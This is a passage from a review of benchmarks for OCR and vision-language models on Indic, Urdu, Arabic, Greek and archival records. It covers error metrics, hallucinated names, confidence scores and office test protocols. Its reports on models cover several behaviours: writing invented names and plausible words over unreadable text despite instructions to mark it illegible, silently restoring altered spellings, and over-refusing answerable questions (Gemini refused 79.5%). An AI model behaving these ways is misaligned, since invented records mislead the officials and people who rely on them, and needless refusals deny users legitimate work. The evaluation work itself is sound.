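The usual setting is *β* = 2, which gives *R* more weight, and the result is multiplied by 100 so that a perfect match scores 100. One wrong character prevents a match in every run that contains it, so chrF++ falls faster than the CER rises. For example, a five-character word with its middle character wrong still matches on four of its five single characters, two of its four pairs and none of its three runs of three.

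All ten systems scored between 91 and 98 on the clean sentences, but their scores on the scans spanned 76 points. DeepSeek-OCR, Unlimited-OCR and olmOCR are open models built for documents, and the two Qwen models are general-purpose open vision-language models. The last three columns refer to the scans.

| System | chrF++, clean | chrF++, scans | Median CER (%) | Mean CER (%) | Images with CER above 50% (%) |
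|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.5 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| Mistral OCR | 97.6 | 77.6 | 0.0 | 90.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.9 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.5 | 58.5 | 12.5 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EasyOCR | 93.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 | 34.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.3 | 45.4 | 20.3 | 26.4 | 14.7 |
| olmOCR-7B | 93.4 | 40.5 | 20.0 | 59.1 | 12.0 |
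| Unlimited-OCR | 91.0 | 24.7 | 50.0 | 359.8 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 93.8 | 10.4 | 100.0 | 112.0 | 89.0 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tied on the clean sentences but were 28 points apart on the scans. On the scans, GPT-5.5 did no better than EasyOCR and scored below Qwen3-VL-8B, which anyone can download and run on a single graphics card. A buyer could not have predicted this from English results either, because GPT-5.5 and olmOCR both do well on English documents.

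Artificial damage didn't predict the result. When Singh blurred the clean sentences or lowered their resolution, EasyOCR's CER rose only from 2.8% to 3.1%. The heavier artificial damage in GlotOCR Bench reduced model performance more.

The drop from clean sentences to scans has several causes that can't be separated in this study. The sentences are modern Hindi, while the scans come from a collection of historical Sanskrit type and show single words or short phrases, so language, length and typeface change along with image quality. Such short text also puts systems built for whole pages at a disadvantage. DeepSeek-OCR read rendered Devanagari well, so its failure on 89% of the scans may be due more to the cropped words than to the script. Comparisons between the general-purpose models are more reliable because all of them were tested on the same 300 images. Still, this is one author's study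 of one small collection, and the closed models in it now have successors.

In *From Zero to OCR*, Iqbal, Malik and Pervaiz (2026) trained a Kashmiri OCR system entirely on rendered images of text. Kashmiri is written in Nastaliq, a sloping style of Arabic script. The system's character error rate (CER) was 10.0% on rendered pages, 18.5% on pages of a typeset book and 49.8% on damaged historical documents. A system whose training included real scans would probably lose less accuracy on them.

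Iqbal and colleagues also found that a common way of preparing Arabic-script text for rendering silently deleted the Kashmiri vowel marks, so the reference text contained marks that the images didn't. Rendering the text correctly cut the same model's character error rate from 35.2% to 10.2%. An office that renders its own test images should have someone who reads the script check a few before it trusts any score.

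### When the mean misleads

On Singh's blurred sentences, DeepSeek-OCR had the lowest median CER of the systems tested (1.5%) but a mean of 73.7%. It got stuck repeating itself on two of the 100 sentences. One of those outputs was 71.6 times as long as the true text and alone added about 71 points to the mean.

Mistral OCR's results on the scans follow the same pattern. It read at least half the images perfectly but got more than half the characters wrong in 8% of them, which took its mean CER to 90.7%. That mean is far worse than EasyOCR's, although Mistral OCR does better on every other measure in the table. Runaway outputs are among the easiest errors to catch, because software can reject any text several times longer than the page could hold. That check would miss a misread plot number, which has the right length.

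The median has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't reflect how bad the worst pages are as long as they are fewer than half. In Pipatanakul (2026), *How Far Can Synthetic Data Take Thai OCR?*, one model trained on synthetic pages had a median character error rate of 1.8% on 301 real printed pages and a mean of 16.2%. Training on real pages instead lowered the median only slightly, to 1.3%, but cut the mean to 9.8%. A buyer who compared only the medians would have missed most of this improvement.

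Evaluators can also calculate mean CER in two ways. They can average the CER of each page, or divide total edits by total characters, which gives long pages more weight. For DeepSeek-OCR's blurred sentences, the first method gives 73.7% and the second 111.8%, so evaluators should state which one they use.

### What each kind of system gets wrong

A test set has to contain the kinds of characters that models misread, which differ from model to model. In Singh's error counts on the clean sentences, which leave out the runaway outputs, joined consonants, vowel signs and the dot that changes a consonant account for 83 of Qwen2.5-VL's 203 errors, 160 of Unlimited-OCR's 255 and 108 of DeepSeek-OCR's 158, but only 20 of EasyOCR's 197. EasyOCR's errors were mostly in digits, punctuation and letters that look alike.

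Several systems confused some of the same pairs of letters, such as ब and व (*b* and *v*) or म and भ (*m* and *bh*). The look-alike count also includes some harmless errors, where a system wrote a Hindi full stop as a Latin one.

The VLMs' errors are especially worrying in names, because a wrong vowel sign or a missing dot can turn one person's name into another's.

A second model that corrects the OCR output needs its own test. Singh trained one on 6,000 pairs of EasyOCR output and true text. It raised EasyOCR's chrF++ by 1.2 to 1.5 points, but CER got worse on blurred and low-resolution images. The same corrector made the text worse when applied to the output of Qwen2.5-VL, Unlimited-OCR or DeepSeek-OCR on clean images, because it had learned to correct EasyOCR's mistakes.

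### Handwriting

Handwriting also varies from writer to writer. To isolate this variation, Singh, Prakash and Lone (2026) had 531 people copy out the same six Hindi couplets for *DohaScript*. Sarvam AI's document reader had a character error rate (CER) of 13.8% on these pages and got 27.2% of words wrong. The best of several Tesseract settings had a CER of 59.4%.

The researchers then had an image generator produce 60 pages of the same couplets in imitation handwriting. Sarvam's CER on those was 6.5%, less than half the 13.8% on real handwriting, so synthetic handwriting, like rendered print, makes a system look more accurate than it is. Even the 13.8% may understate the errors a system would make on unfamiliar text, because the couplets are standard school texts. A model that has seen them many times can fill in an illegible word from memory, which it can't do with a landowner's name.

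The largest set of results on whole handwritten pages comes from Bhattacharyya, Mondal and Jawahar, in *IndicPage-OCR*. They tested up to eleven systems on 500 pages each in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, taken from real digitisation work. These are some of the Bengali results:

| System | CER (%) | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam OCR | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| IndicPage-OCR | 2.2 | 7.2 |
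| Chandra OCR | 12.4 | 36.1 |
| EasyOCR | 29.4 | 66.7 |
| Tesseract | 81.2 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 385.8 | 270.9 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 801.6 | 699.7 |

Without medians, readers can't tell whether the systems with error rates far above 100% generated excessive text for every page or only for a few.

The researchers built IndicPage-OCR from an open page reader trained on Chinese and English. They left the part that processes the image unchanged and retrained the part that writes the text, first on single words, then lines, then pages. The order mattered a great deal. Training on Bengali pages alone gave a CER of 28.4%. Out-of-focus blur raised the model's word error in Hindi from 8.1% to 14.5%.

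IndicPage-OCR's good score may not carry over to an office's own pages. Its training and test pages come from the same in-house collection, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't report whether the same writers appear in both. The commercial systems had no such advantage, as far as outsiders can tell, but their scores also depend on the collection. Sarvam's CER on Hindi handwriting was 4.2% on this collection and 13.8% on the *DohaScript* pages. The two tests may have used different versions of Sarvam's software, but differences between the pages are at least as likely an explanation, since some of the 531 *DohaScript* writers were schoolchildren and some photographed their pages with a phone.

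Urdu handwriting is harder still, at least for general-purpose models. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan, November 2026) tested six systems on 2,465 single lines by 336 writers. The character error rate was 17.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 26.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 48.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. UTRNet-Large, a recogniser trained on printed Urdu, had a rate of 30.8%. A recogniser trained on Urdu handwriting would probably have done better, but the test didn't include one.

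Claude refused to transcribe five of the lines and explained that they were too hard to read. The researchers inspected the images and found that even a fluent reader would struggle with them. Such refusals would be useful to an office if they were more common. But Claude got about a quarter of the characters wrong in the lines it did transcribe, so refusals can't replace a confidence score.

### Marathi legal documents

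Indian police stations and district courts still write many of their records by hand. For *Seeing Justice Clearly* (2025), Nigam, Shukla and colleagues collected about 60 scanned Marathi legal documents that mix handwriting, print, stamps and tables on the same pages, and tried to translate them into English. Two native speakers wrote a reference translation of each document, and a legal language expert checked their work.

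The researchers compared two designs. In the first, an OCR engine (Tesseract, EasyOCR or PaddleOCR) read the page and one of two translation models translated the text into English, giving six combinations. In the second, a VLM translated the image directly into English.

The study lists character and word error rates as its measures but publishes no figures for either, so its results are only descriptive. EasyOCR was the best of the three engines. The engines read printed passages reasonably well but dropped or misread handwriting, including dates. Translation then made the errors worse. For example, a label that means "date of change" came out as the date of a share transfer, which is a different event in a property file.

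The VLMs made worse errors. One page recorded a land sale, with a survey number, an area and a price. Chitrarth described it as the record of a meeting and supplied names for the people present. Maya-8B described it as a student's notes. Ovis2-16B correctly identified an official ledger but added an account holder and an amount that are not in the reference translation.

These were fairly small open models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would very likely do better. The test would still have a weakness, because scoring only the final English doesn't separate reading errors from translation errors. An office needs to know which one to fix, so it should score the Marathi text first.

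### Land records and sixteenths

*KhatianDoc* (Hasan, Ratul and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 107 khatians, the records of landholdings in Bangladesh. All were printed forms that clerks had filled in by hand. People transcribed every field without OCR software, and a lawyer experienced in land law checked each transcription.

Many khatians give an owner's share in an old system of fractions with its own written signs. A whole is 16 ana, an ana is 20 ganda, and a ganda is 4 kora, with two smaller units below that. Hasan and colleagues call this a base-16 system, although only the first step divides by 16. A share of 3 ana, 5 ganda and 2 kora works out as

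$$3\times\tfrac{1}{16} + 5\times\tfrac{1}{320} + 2\times\tfrac{1}{1280} = 0.1875 + 0.015625 + 0.0015625 = 0.2046875$$

or just over a fifth of the holding. If a model reads the 3 ana as 4, the owner gains a sixteenth of the land on paper, at the expense of the other owners.

The models did badly on all four tasks:

- **Reading the signs.** Given 95 cropped images of fractions, no model got more than one exactly right. Several wrote ordinary digits with a slash, which looks like a fraction but has the wrong value.
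- **Converting them.** Given the signs as text, together with the conversion rules, the best model got 6 of 95 right. The models that returned numbers were off by 0.40 to 0.42 on average. Answering 0.3935, the average share, every time would have been off by only 0.237.
- **Extracting table rows.** The best score was 25.8% on F1, a measure that combines how many of the extracted values are right with how many of the true ones the model found.
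- **Answering questions about a record.** On 118 of the 300 questions, including all those about an owner's share, none of the six models gave a single correct answer.

The conversion result is less alarming than it looks because the instructions required the number alone and allowed at most 30 tokens, which left the models no room to work through the sum. An office shouldn't ask a model to do this arithmetic. A few lines of code can convert a share without error once a person or model has read the signs correctly, so the first task, reading the signs, is the one that matters.

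The six models were also mostly small or old, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. All 107 records came from a single village area. Munim and colleagues, whose own system is a small model trained on such registers, also tested newer commercial models on khatians and averaged the scores across fields. On full records, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81% after seeing two solved examples, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 50% without examples. On index pages, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 79% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.5%.

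So the near-total failure in *KhatianDoc* doesn't apply to the best current models. It is still unclear whether those models can read ana signs, because the instructions in Munim and colleagues' test describe shares as decimals. The 17.5% compares poorly with the 2.1% CER that a Gemini Flash model had on handwritten Bengali pages. The model versions may differ, and the material does too, since a column of plot numbers lacks the context that sentences provide.

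### Sideways pages

People scan pages sideways and upside down, which raises word error far more for some models than for others. *Seeing Straight* (Goswami, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 328 printed pages in 11 Indian languages, split evenly among rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Word error rose from 47% with all pages upright to 84% with the mixed orientations for Llama 4 Maverick, from 26% to 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 48% to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

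The researchers also trained a small classifier to detect which way up a page is. It was right for 93% of the pages, and rotating pages according to its predictions brought Llama 4 back to 47%. This matches the result on upright pages to two decimal places even though the classifier got 24 pages wrong, so it is safest to treat 47% as a best case. The test didn't cover handwriting or slightly tilted pages.

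### A test protocol

The office should scan its test pages on its own equipment. If the archive is mixed, the office should divide it by place, period, writer and type of form, and draw pages at random within each group. Drawing at random from the whole archive works if the archive is uniform, but in a mixed one it can miss the small groups where a system fails.

The test set needs a larger share of pages from small groups than the archive has, and the overall score must then weight each group by its share of the archive. Suppose 90% of the archive's pages are recent and the model misreads 2% of their fields, while the other 10% are old and it misreads 20% of theirs. The overall error rate is 3.8%, which is nearly double the rate for recent pages and less than a fifth of the rate for old ones.

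Accuracy can vary between villages even within one district. Munim and colleagues' system had a median field score of 98.6% across 15 villages not seen in training, but the scores ranged from 81.7% to 99.4%. The lowest-scoring village had only 18 pages, which is too few to say much about accuracy there but enough to justify checking more pages.

Pages from one village tend to share handwriting and style, so Munim and colleagues drew whole villages at random, with repeats, and recalculated the score many times. The middle 95% of the results gave an interval from 92.3% to 98.2% for the index pages, or about 3 points either way. If all 5,122 pages were independent, the interval would extend no more than about 0.6 points either way. The pages therefore estimate the average score no more precisely than about 200 independent pages would. Adding villages would narrow the interval much faster than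 adding pages from the same 15.

Keeping the same writers out of both training and test data is harder, because registers seldom name the clerk. Munim and colleagues warn that one clerk may have written the registers of several villages. Keeping a village out of the training data therefore doesn't guarantee unfamiliar handwriting. Pipatanakul's Thai handwriting test uses one page per writer and keeps those writers out of training. Yaqoob and colleagues sorted the pages by eye to find writers who appeared under more than one label. An office can sort a few hundred pages the same way.

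Tests should score models field by field. *MedDocBench*, a test of 12 vision-language models on clinical forms in two languages, found that accuracy in transcribing text did not reliably predict accuracy in filling in fields. Tests should also score different kinds of field separately. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), which tested 17 models on maternity records, separates tick-box choices, values with a fixed format such as dates, and free text.

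The office has to settle the scoring rules before it sees any results. In *MedDocBench*, switching the clean-up of field names and values on or off changed the models' scores by 0.13 to 0.46. In a test by Hasan and colleagues, GPT-4o mini wrote Western digits on 97 of the 107 records, so even correctly read numbers counted as wrong. Scores in that test could also be too high, because two of the six heading fields had the same value on every record and a third was usually blank. A model could score nearly 50% on those six fields without reading the page. The rules should convert digits to one script, define when a blank counts as correct, and leave out any field that never varies.

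For each group of pages, the office should then report the mean and median share of wrong fields per page, and the rate of catastrophic failures. Singh counts a CER above 50% as catastrophic, and for records the equivalent is a page with more than half its fields wrong. If the median is zero and the catastrophic rate is 8%, the office should find out what the bad pages have in common, since a scanning fault or one clerk's handwriting may account for most of them. The office can reuse the same pages whenever the supplier changes the model, as long as nobody has used them to train it.

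## Finding errors that look like correct text

When a model replaces a rare surname with a common one, the error is easy to miss because the output looks normal, unlike a record with half its fields wrong. Researchers usually use the term "hallucination", or sometimes "unsupported text", for fluent output that does not appear on the page. Some hallucinations are whole invented lines, but many are single words that differ from the written word by a letter or two.

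### How a likely word replaces the written one

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, gives a rough picture of how a VLM balances the image against the patterns of ordinary text:

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{image}) \propto P(\text{image} \mid \text{text}) \times P(\text{text})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate reading fits the marks on the page, and the second measures how common that reading is. A VLM doesn't calculate the two separately, but its training has a similar effect.

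Suppose a register contains the woman's name রহিমা (Rahima), but the last vowel sign is faint. Without that sign, the name is রহিম (Rahim), a man's name. If the marks fit Rahima three times better than Rahim, but Rahim is five times as common in the training text, the odds are 5 to 3 in favour of Rahim and the model writes the wrong name. If the sign were clear and the marks fitted Rahima a hundred times better, the odds would be 20 to 1 in favour of Rahima.

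Even when the scan is sharp, a model that has seen few examples of a script can't reliably tell similar letters apart, so it relies more on patterns it has learned from text. Those patterns may come from the wrong language, as with the VLMs that mistook Kazakh in Arabic script for Arabic or Farsi.

Names are easy to misread because the surrounding words seldom show which name is right, and a model may read a rare name as a common one that looks like it. It may also read the old spelling of a village's name as the modern one. Context doesn't show which number is right, and a wrong number looks as normal as the correct one.

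Reviewers can miss these errors because people, like models, recognise familiar words from partial evidence. A reviewer who has just read "Rahim" in clean type may see "Rahim" in the faint handwriting. A spelling checker won't flag these errors either. None of the studies below measured how often reviewers miss them.

### Tests with altered letters

Researchers test whether a model is reading or guessing by altering the text, rendering it clearly and checking whether the model reproduces the alteration. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* with 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They changed about 5% of the characters on each page in one of three ways: scrambling them ("standard" became "sdanartd"), substituting look-alikes ("stsndord") or replacing them at random to produce a meaningless string. They treated the altered text as the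 correct answer.

The test covered 15 systems. On English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of the two traditional OCR engines by at most 0.7 percentage points. The rate rose by up to 3.4 points for VLMs built for documents and up to 6.9 for general-purpose VLMs. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, whose error rate rose by no more than 0.2 points, so a VLM can transcribe odd spellings faithfully.

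The table shows what happened on the English pages with scrambled words. The last two columns cover words that nobody had altered.

| System | Scrambled words wrong (%) | Share of those errors that restored the original word (%) | Words wrong on clean pages (%) | Unaltered words wrong on scrambled pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60 | 0.0 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Tesseract | 0.69 | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
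| MinerU2.5-Pro | 1.15 | 16.2 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00 | 27.4 | 0.35 | 2.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37 | 24.0 | 0.73 | 2.45 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81 | 58.6 | 0.42 | 3.76 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40 | 46.4 | 1.34 | 7.89 |

Measuring how often the models restored the original word as a share of their errors makes this sound more frequent than it is. olmOCR-2 made errors on only 4.81% of the scrambled words and restored the original in 58.6% of those errors, so it silently corrected just under 3% of the scrambled words. InternVL3.5 silently corrected about 5%.

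The alterations also made the models worse at reading the ordinary words nearby. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-4B tied on clean, correctly spelled pages, each getting 0.35% of words wrong, but on scrambled pages Qwen's error rate on the unaltered words was five times Gemini's.

Lee and colleagues then highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and asked a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to read it. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of scrambled cases and 6.0% of look-alike cases, but never when the letters were random, since a random string has no likely word near it. It restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, but none of the 138 words with eight or more. If that pattern holds in other scripts, short names are at greater risk of this error than long ones.

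In about 4% of cases the model answered with a different word altogether, usually a prominent one from elsewhere on the page. For example, it gave "likability" for "Meryl" in an article about leadership. Similar wrong answers made up 2.8% of the replies for unaltered words, so some of these errors may come from trouble finding the highlight.

A larger model doesn't necessarily fix this. In an earlier, smaller version of the study under the same title, Lee, Mohta and colleagues tested a Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion parameters. When it misread look-alike words in scientific papers, it restored the original word 80% of the time, compared with 64% for the 4-billion-parameter version.

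Telling a model to copy misspellings exactly helps somewhat. In the later study, the instruction removed about 30% to 50% of the extra errors in two small Qwen models. But it also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%, so an office should test the instruction on ordinary pages before adopting it.

All of this used printed text in three languages with far more data than most. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) studied harder material: 90 scanned pages from Ancient Greek editions and 3,197 scanned lines from Arabic books. It compared five open VLMs with Tesseract and with Kraken, an open recogniser trained on the same kind of books as the test pages. For the alteration test, the researchers rendered other Greek and Arabic texts and, in the most extreme version, shuffled the letters of each sentence among its words.

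| System | Median CER, Greek scans (%) | Median CER, Arabic scans (%) | Rise in CER with shuffled letters, Greek (points) | Rise in CER with shuffled letters, Arabic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Tesseract | 7.5 | 24.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4.1 | 15.4 | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.1 | 11.3 | 16.9 | 10.6 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 6.4 | 10.5 | 17.1 | 11.3 |
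| DeepSeek-OCR | 6.7 | 20.8 | 12.6 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8.0 | 17.6 | 42.5 | 26.2 |

When letters were shuffled, every VLM lost more accuracy than either traditional recogniser in both languages. Shuffling whole words instead added at most 1.7 points to any VLM's error, so the models seem to depend much more on familiar spellings than on familiar sentences. Karamolegkou and colleagues caution that VLMs may simply find unfamiliar letter sequences harder to read, which would raise their error rate even without silent correction.

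They tested this on the real scans with a measure called image gain. For each token *t* that a model had produced, they compared the probability it assigned with and without the image:

$$\text{image gain} = \log \frac{P_{\text{with image}}(t)}{P_{\text{without image}}(t)}$$

A gain near zero means that the model would have been about as likely to write the token without seeing the page. In Greek, olmOCR-2's wrong words had a lower gain than its smaller slips, such as a missed accent, which is consistent with guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong words had a higher gain than its smaller slips, so they depended heavily on the image. Some fluent errors are therefore misreadings that happen to spell a word, and an office can't tell from the output whether an error is a misreading or a guess.

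For a reviewer, the number of errors that look like real words matters more than their cause. In Arabic, 44.5% of the VLMs' misreads were real words, compared with 34.3% for Tesseract and 21.9% for Kraken. But Tesseract misread so many words that it made about as many real-word errors as either olmOCR-2 or Qwen3-VL-8B. Multiplying each share by the number of misreads gives roughly 3,700 real-word errors for Tesseract, 3,600 for olmOCR-2 and 3,800 for Qwen3-VL-8B, on about 32,900 words. Kraken, the only recogniser that had learned from similar books, made about 760.

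Kraken's errors were also easier to isolate because they fell on fewer lines. Kraken and LightOnOCR had the same median character error rate on the Greek pages, but Kraken transcribed 53% of lines perfectly and LightOnOCR 27%.

Photographs of signs give the same general result as documents. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited a "MOTEL" sign to read "MMOTEL", and models still answered "MOTEL". On 1,730 questions about photographs, chosen to include many isolated numbers, word fragments and rare words, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 45.3, compared with 96.8 for people. The models tested are now old, and street signs are harder to read than forms, so this gap is weak evidence of how well current models read scanned records.

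### Invented names behind a low error rate

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño et al., 2026) tested 17 open systems on 175 typewritten pages from the time of Uruguay's military dictatorship (1973–1985). The pages come from noisy microfilm, and human rights investigators use the archive to trace what happened to people.

The VLMs did better than the four traditional engines on the usual measures. Their median word error rates ranged from 5.0% to 16.1%, compared with 22.4% to 62.3% for the traditional engines. The best VLM, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode, had a median character error rate (CER) of 1.7%, against 5.7% for docTR, the best traditional engine. But Qwen failed badly on a few pages, which raised its mean CER to 11.2%, slightly above docTR's 10.2%.

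The researchers read the transcriptions and found errors that barely affect these figures. VLMs added names to lists of people, including lists that were easy to read. They replaced one person or country with another, mostly where the type was clear. They also corrected some of the typists' misspellings and left others, so a reader can't assume that the spelling is original or that it has been standardised.

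Like a misread plot number, a replaced surname barely raises the CER, but in a police file it can put a different person under suspicion. An added name is harder to catch, because a reviewer who checks that every name on the page appears in the output will not notice an extra one. The reviewer also has to check that every name in the output appears on the page.

Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them, so we can't tell from the study whether they affect one page in ten or one in a hundred. The examples do show that transcriptions can include invented people even when the median CER is under 2%. An office that needs a rate should count added, missing and substituted names separately on its own test pages.

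### Text that nobody can read

One part of a Uruguayan page had no recoverable text. Most of the VLMs produced plausible words for it, even though their instructions were not to invent anything and to write "[ilegible]" where the text was unreadable. The words differed from model to model, which suggests that they came from the models and not from the page.

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this behaviour with KIE-HVQA, a set of 400 questions about images such as identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions. Blur or blots have been added to the characters needed for the answer. The model must copy legible characters, copy damaged characters that a person could still recognise and mark them as damaged, and leave a space for each character that nobody could recognise. If a blot covers the "ti" in "Beautiful", the right answer has a gap there, even though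 any reader of English could fill it.

Scores out of 100 measure how closely the answer matches. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 35.0, GPT-4o 30.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6. A small open model that He and colleagues trained on such damage reached 58.1, so training can teach a model to leave gaps. The scores measure more than guessing. GPT-4o scored only 22.8 on the legible characters, lower than on the damaged ones. It can certainly read clear print, so much of its trouble must have been with sorting the characters into the required categories.

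All of the tested models date from mid-2025 or earlier. A newer test suggests that how often models detect unanswerable questions depends heavily on the instructions. In *Beyond Blind Compliance*, Zhou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested 15 models on VeriOCRBench, which has 1,600 questions that can't be answered from the image and 200 that can. Some of the unanswerable questions depended on blurred or hidden text, and others contained a false claim or left out a necessary fact. With no warning, GPT-5 detected the problem 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the models, 50%. When told to check first whether the task was possible, GPT-5 detected it 84% of the time and Claude 85%.

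As a side effect, models also refused questions they could have answered. GPT-5 refused 9.5% of these valid questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 79.5%. A milder instruction to check only if needed cut Gemini's refusals to 19.5% and raised the share of problems it detected from 61.5% to 81.3%. With GPT-4o, the milder instruction reduced both refusals of valid questions and the share of problems detected.

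An office should therefore tell the model to put a fixed marker in any field it can't read, then count how many unreadable and how many readable fields get the marker on its test pages. If many readable fields get it, staff will spend time typing fields the model could have filled in.

### Which kind of system is safer

Lee and colleagues recommend traditional OCR, or a carefully chosen document VLM, when the transcription must be literal. This is good advice for English print, but its value for other scripts depends on whether a competent traditional recogniser exists.

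olmOCR-2 silently corrected some of the scrambled English words, while Tesseract corrected none. But on clean Korean pages, Tesseract got 40% of words wrong and olmOCR-2 got 4% wrong. On handwritten Bengali, Tesseract's character error rate was above 80%, compared with about 2% for a Gemini model. Silent correction affects a few percent of unusual words, so avoiding it can't make up for Tesseract's much higher error rates.

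Context also helps recover words that are ambiguous from the image alone. In the Greek study, a language model that never saw the page corrected Tesseract's output and lowered its median CER by 0.9 points. But the same procedure made six of the seven systems less accurate in Arabic, so it has to be tested for each language.

For numbers and codes, the evidence favours reading the characters before interpreting them. Lee and colleagues extracted ten-character product codes from 150 real documents. The median F1 was 93.5% when an OCR system transcribed the page and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes, and 68.6% when VLMs read the codes straight from the image in one step. The comparison gives the two-step method an advantage, because Claude is a larger model than the VLMs used in the one-step method. One of those small VLMs, Qwen3.5-4B, still reached 93.8%. The two-step method also needs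 an OCR system that can read the page, and EasyOCR's output from handwritten Bengali registers was too poor for any language model to correct.

A recogniser trained on pages like the office's own, for example with Kraken, is the safer choice for names and numbers. If there isn't one, a VLM is usually the better option for a low-resource script, but the office has to check its output for errors that look like correct text. A VLM also suits an archive that people only want to search, because a spelling the model has corrected may help them find the page.

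### Checks an office can run

Altered test pages show how strongly a particular model is biased towards common words. The office can take a few hundred names from its registers and change one letter or vowel sign in each. It can render some of the altered names with the software that comes with GlotOCR Bench, and have clerks write others on blank forms and scan them. In Indic scripts, swapping whole visible characters works best, because moving a vowel sign by itself can produce a shape that no one would write. Karamolegkou and colleagues took the same precaution with Arabic letters and their marks.

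Testers should also run the unaltered names through the model for comparison. They should report the share of all altered names that the model changed back, since the share of errors can mislead. Pairs of real names are even more informative. If a model often turns Rahima into Rahim but seldom Rahim into Rahima, name frequency is probably affecting its output. If it makes both errors equally often, it is more likely failing to detect the vowel sign. The test forms should also include empty fields and fields covered by an ink blot, to check whether the model fills them in.

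These pages can measure the model's tendency to change names, but they can't show which names it has changed in the real archive. A clerk writing a test form will also probably write more neatly than the clerks of fifty years ago did.

Comparing the output of two different kinds of system shows which fields a person should check. The office runs both systems on every page, converts the digits and encodings to one standard form, and sends any field on which they differ to a person. Suppose a VLM gets 5% of fields wrong, an OCR engine gets 10% wrong, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 14% of fields, and both will be wrong on only 0.5%. If the OCR engine gets 40% wrong instead, they will disagree on at least 41%, and staff will spend most of their time checking fields that the VLM read correctly.

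The systems' errors aren't independent in practice, because bad handwriting affects them all. All seven systems in the Arabic test misread the same 946 words, about 3% of the total. The comparison still catches such a word if the two outputs differ, as they did on the unreadable Uruguayan patch, but not if both systems write the same common name. Two VLMs trained on similar text are more likely to do that than a VLM and an OCR engine. A model trained on another system's output, as Chitrapathak-2 was on Google's, is a poor choice for comparison with that system. Gardella and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of system but didn't test this, so an office should first measure how many errors the comparison catches on its own labelled pages.

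Validation rules need no second model. Software can flag a date that doesn't exist, a sale dated before the buyer's birth, or a plot number outside the village's range. The rules should run after the model has finished. If they are in its instructions, the model may produce a value that satisfies them instead of the one on the page. A value that breaks a rule should go to a person, because the clerk who wrote the page may have made the mistake.

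Range checks catch few misread digits. In a village with plots 1 to 800, misreading one digit of plot 319 can produce 27 other strings, and 24 of them are valid plot numbers. A well-designed check digit, which modern identity numbers often include, catches every such error, but old land registers don't have one. They sometimes have a total to check against instead. The owners' shares in a holding should add up to 16 ana, so misreading 3 ana as 4 makes the total wrong, but swapping two owners' shares doesn't.

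Arithmetic can't be used to check names. The office can compare them with another list, such as a tax roll, but if the model misreads a name as Rahim and someone named Rahim also lives in the village, the wrong name will match.

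## Getting a confidence score and checking it on unfamiliar pages

If a model misreads a name as another real name, the error can pass every rule an office writes to check readings. A confidence score can still help find the error if wrong readings tend to get lower scores than right ones. That depends on how the office computes the score, and a score that works on familiar forms can fail on new ones.

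### Scores from token probabilities

Each time a VLM writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write there. Suppose a register shows plot ৩১৯ (319) with a faint last digit, and the model writes ৩১১ (311). If each digit is one token, the probabilities might be 0.99, 0.96 and 0.62. An office can turn these into a single score in several ways:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
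|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Arithmetic mean | (0.99 + 0.96 + 0.62) / 3 | 0.86 |
| Geometric mean | (0.99 × 0.96 × 0.62)^(1/3) | 0.84 |
| Lowest token | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Product | 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.62 | 0.59 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the wrong number would pass if scored by the first token or either mean, but would go to a person if scored by the lowest token or the product. Averaging makes one doubtful character among clear ones harder to detect, especially in longer fields. With 19 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.62, the arithmetic mean is 0.97.

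The product is the probability the model assigned to the whole string. It falls as fields get longer, so an office that uses it needs a separate threshold for each kind of field.

None of these scores shows what else the model might have written. Entropy does so in part, by measuring how widely the probability is spread over the possible tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

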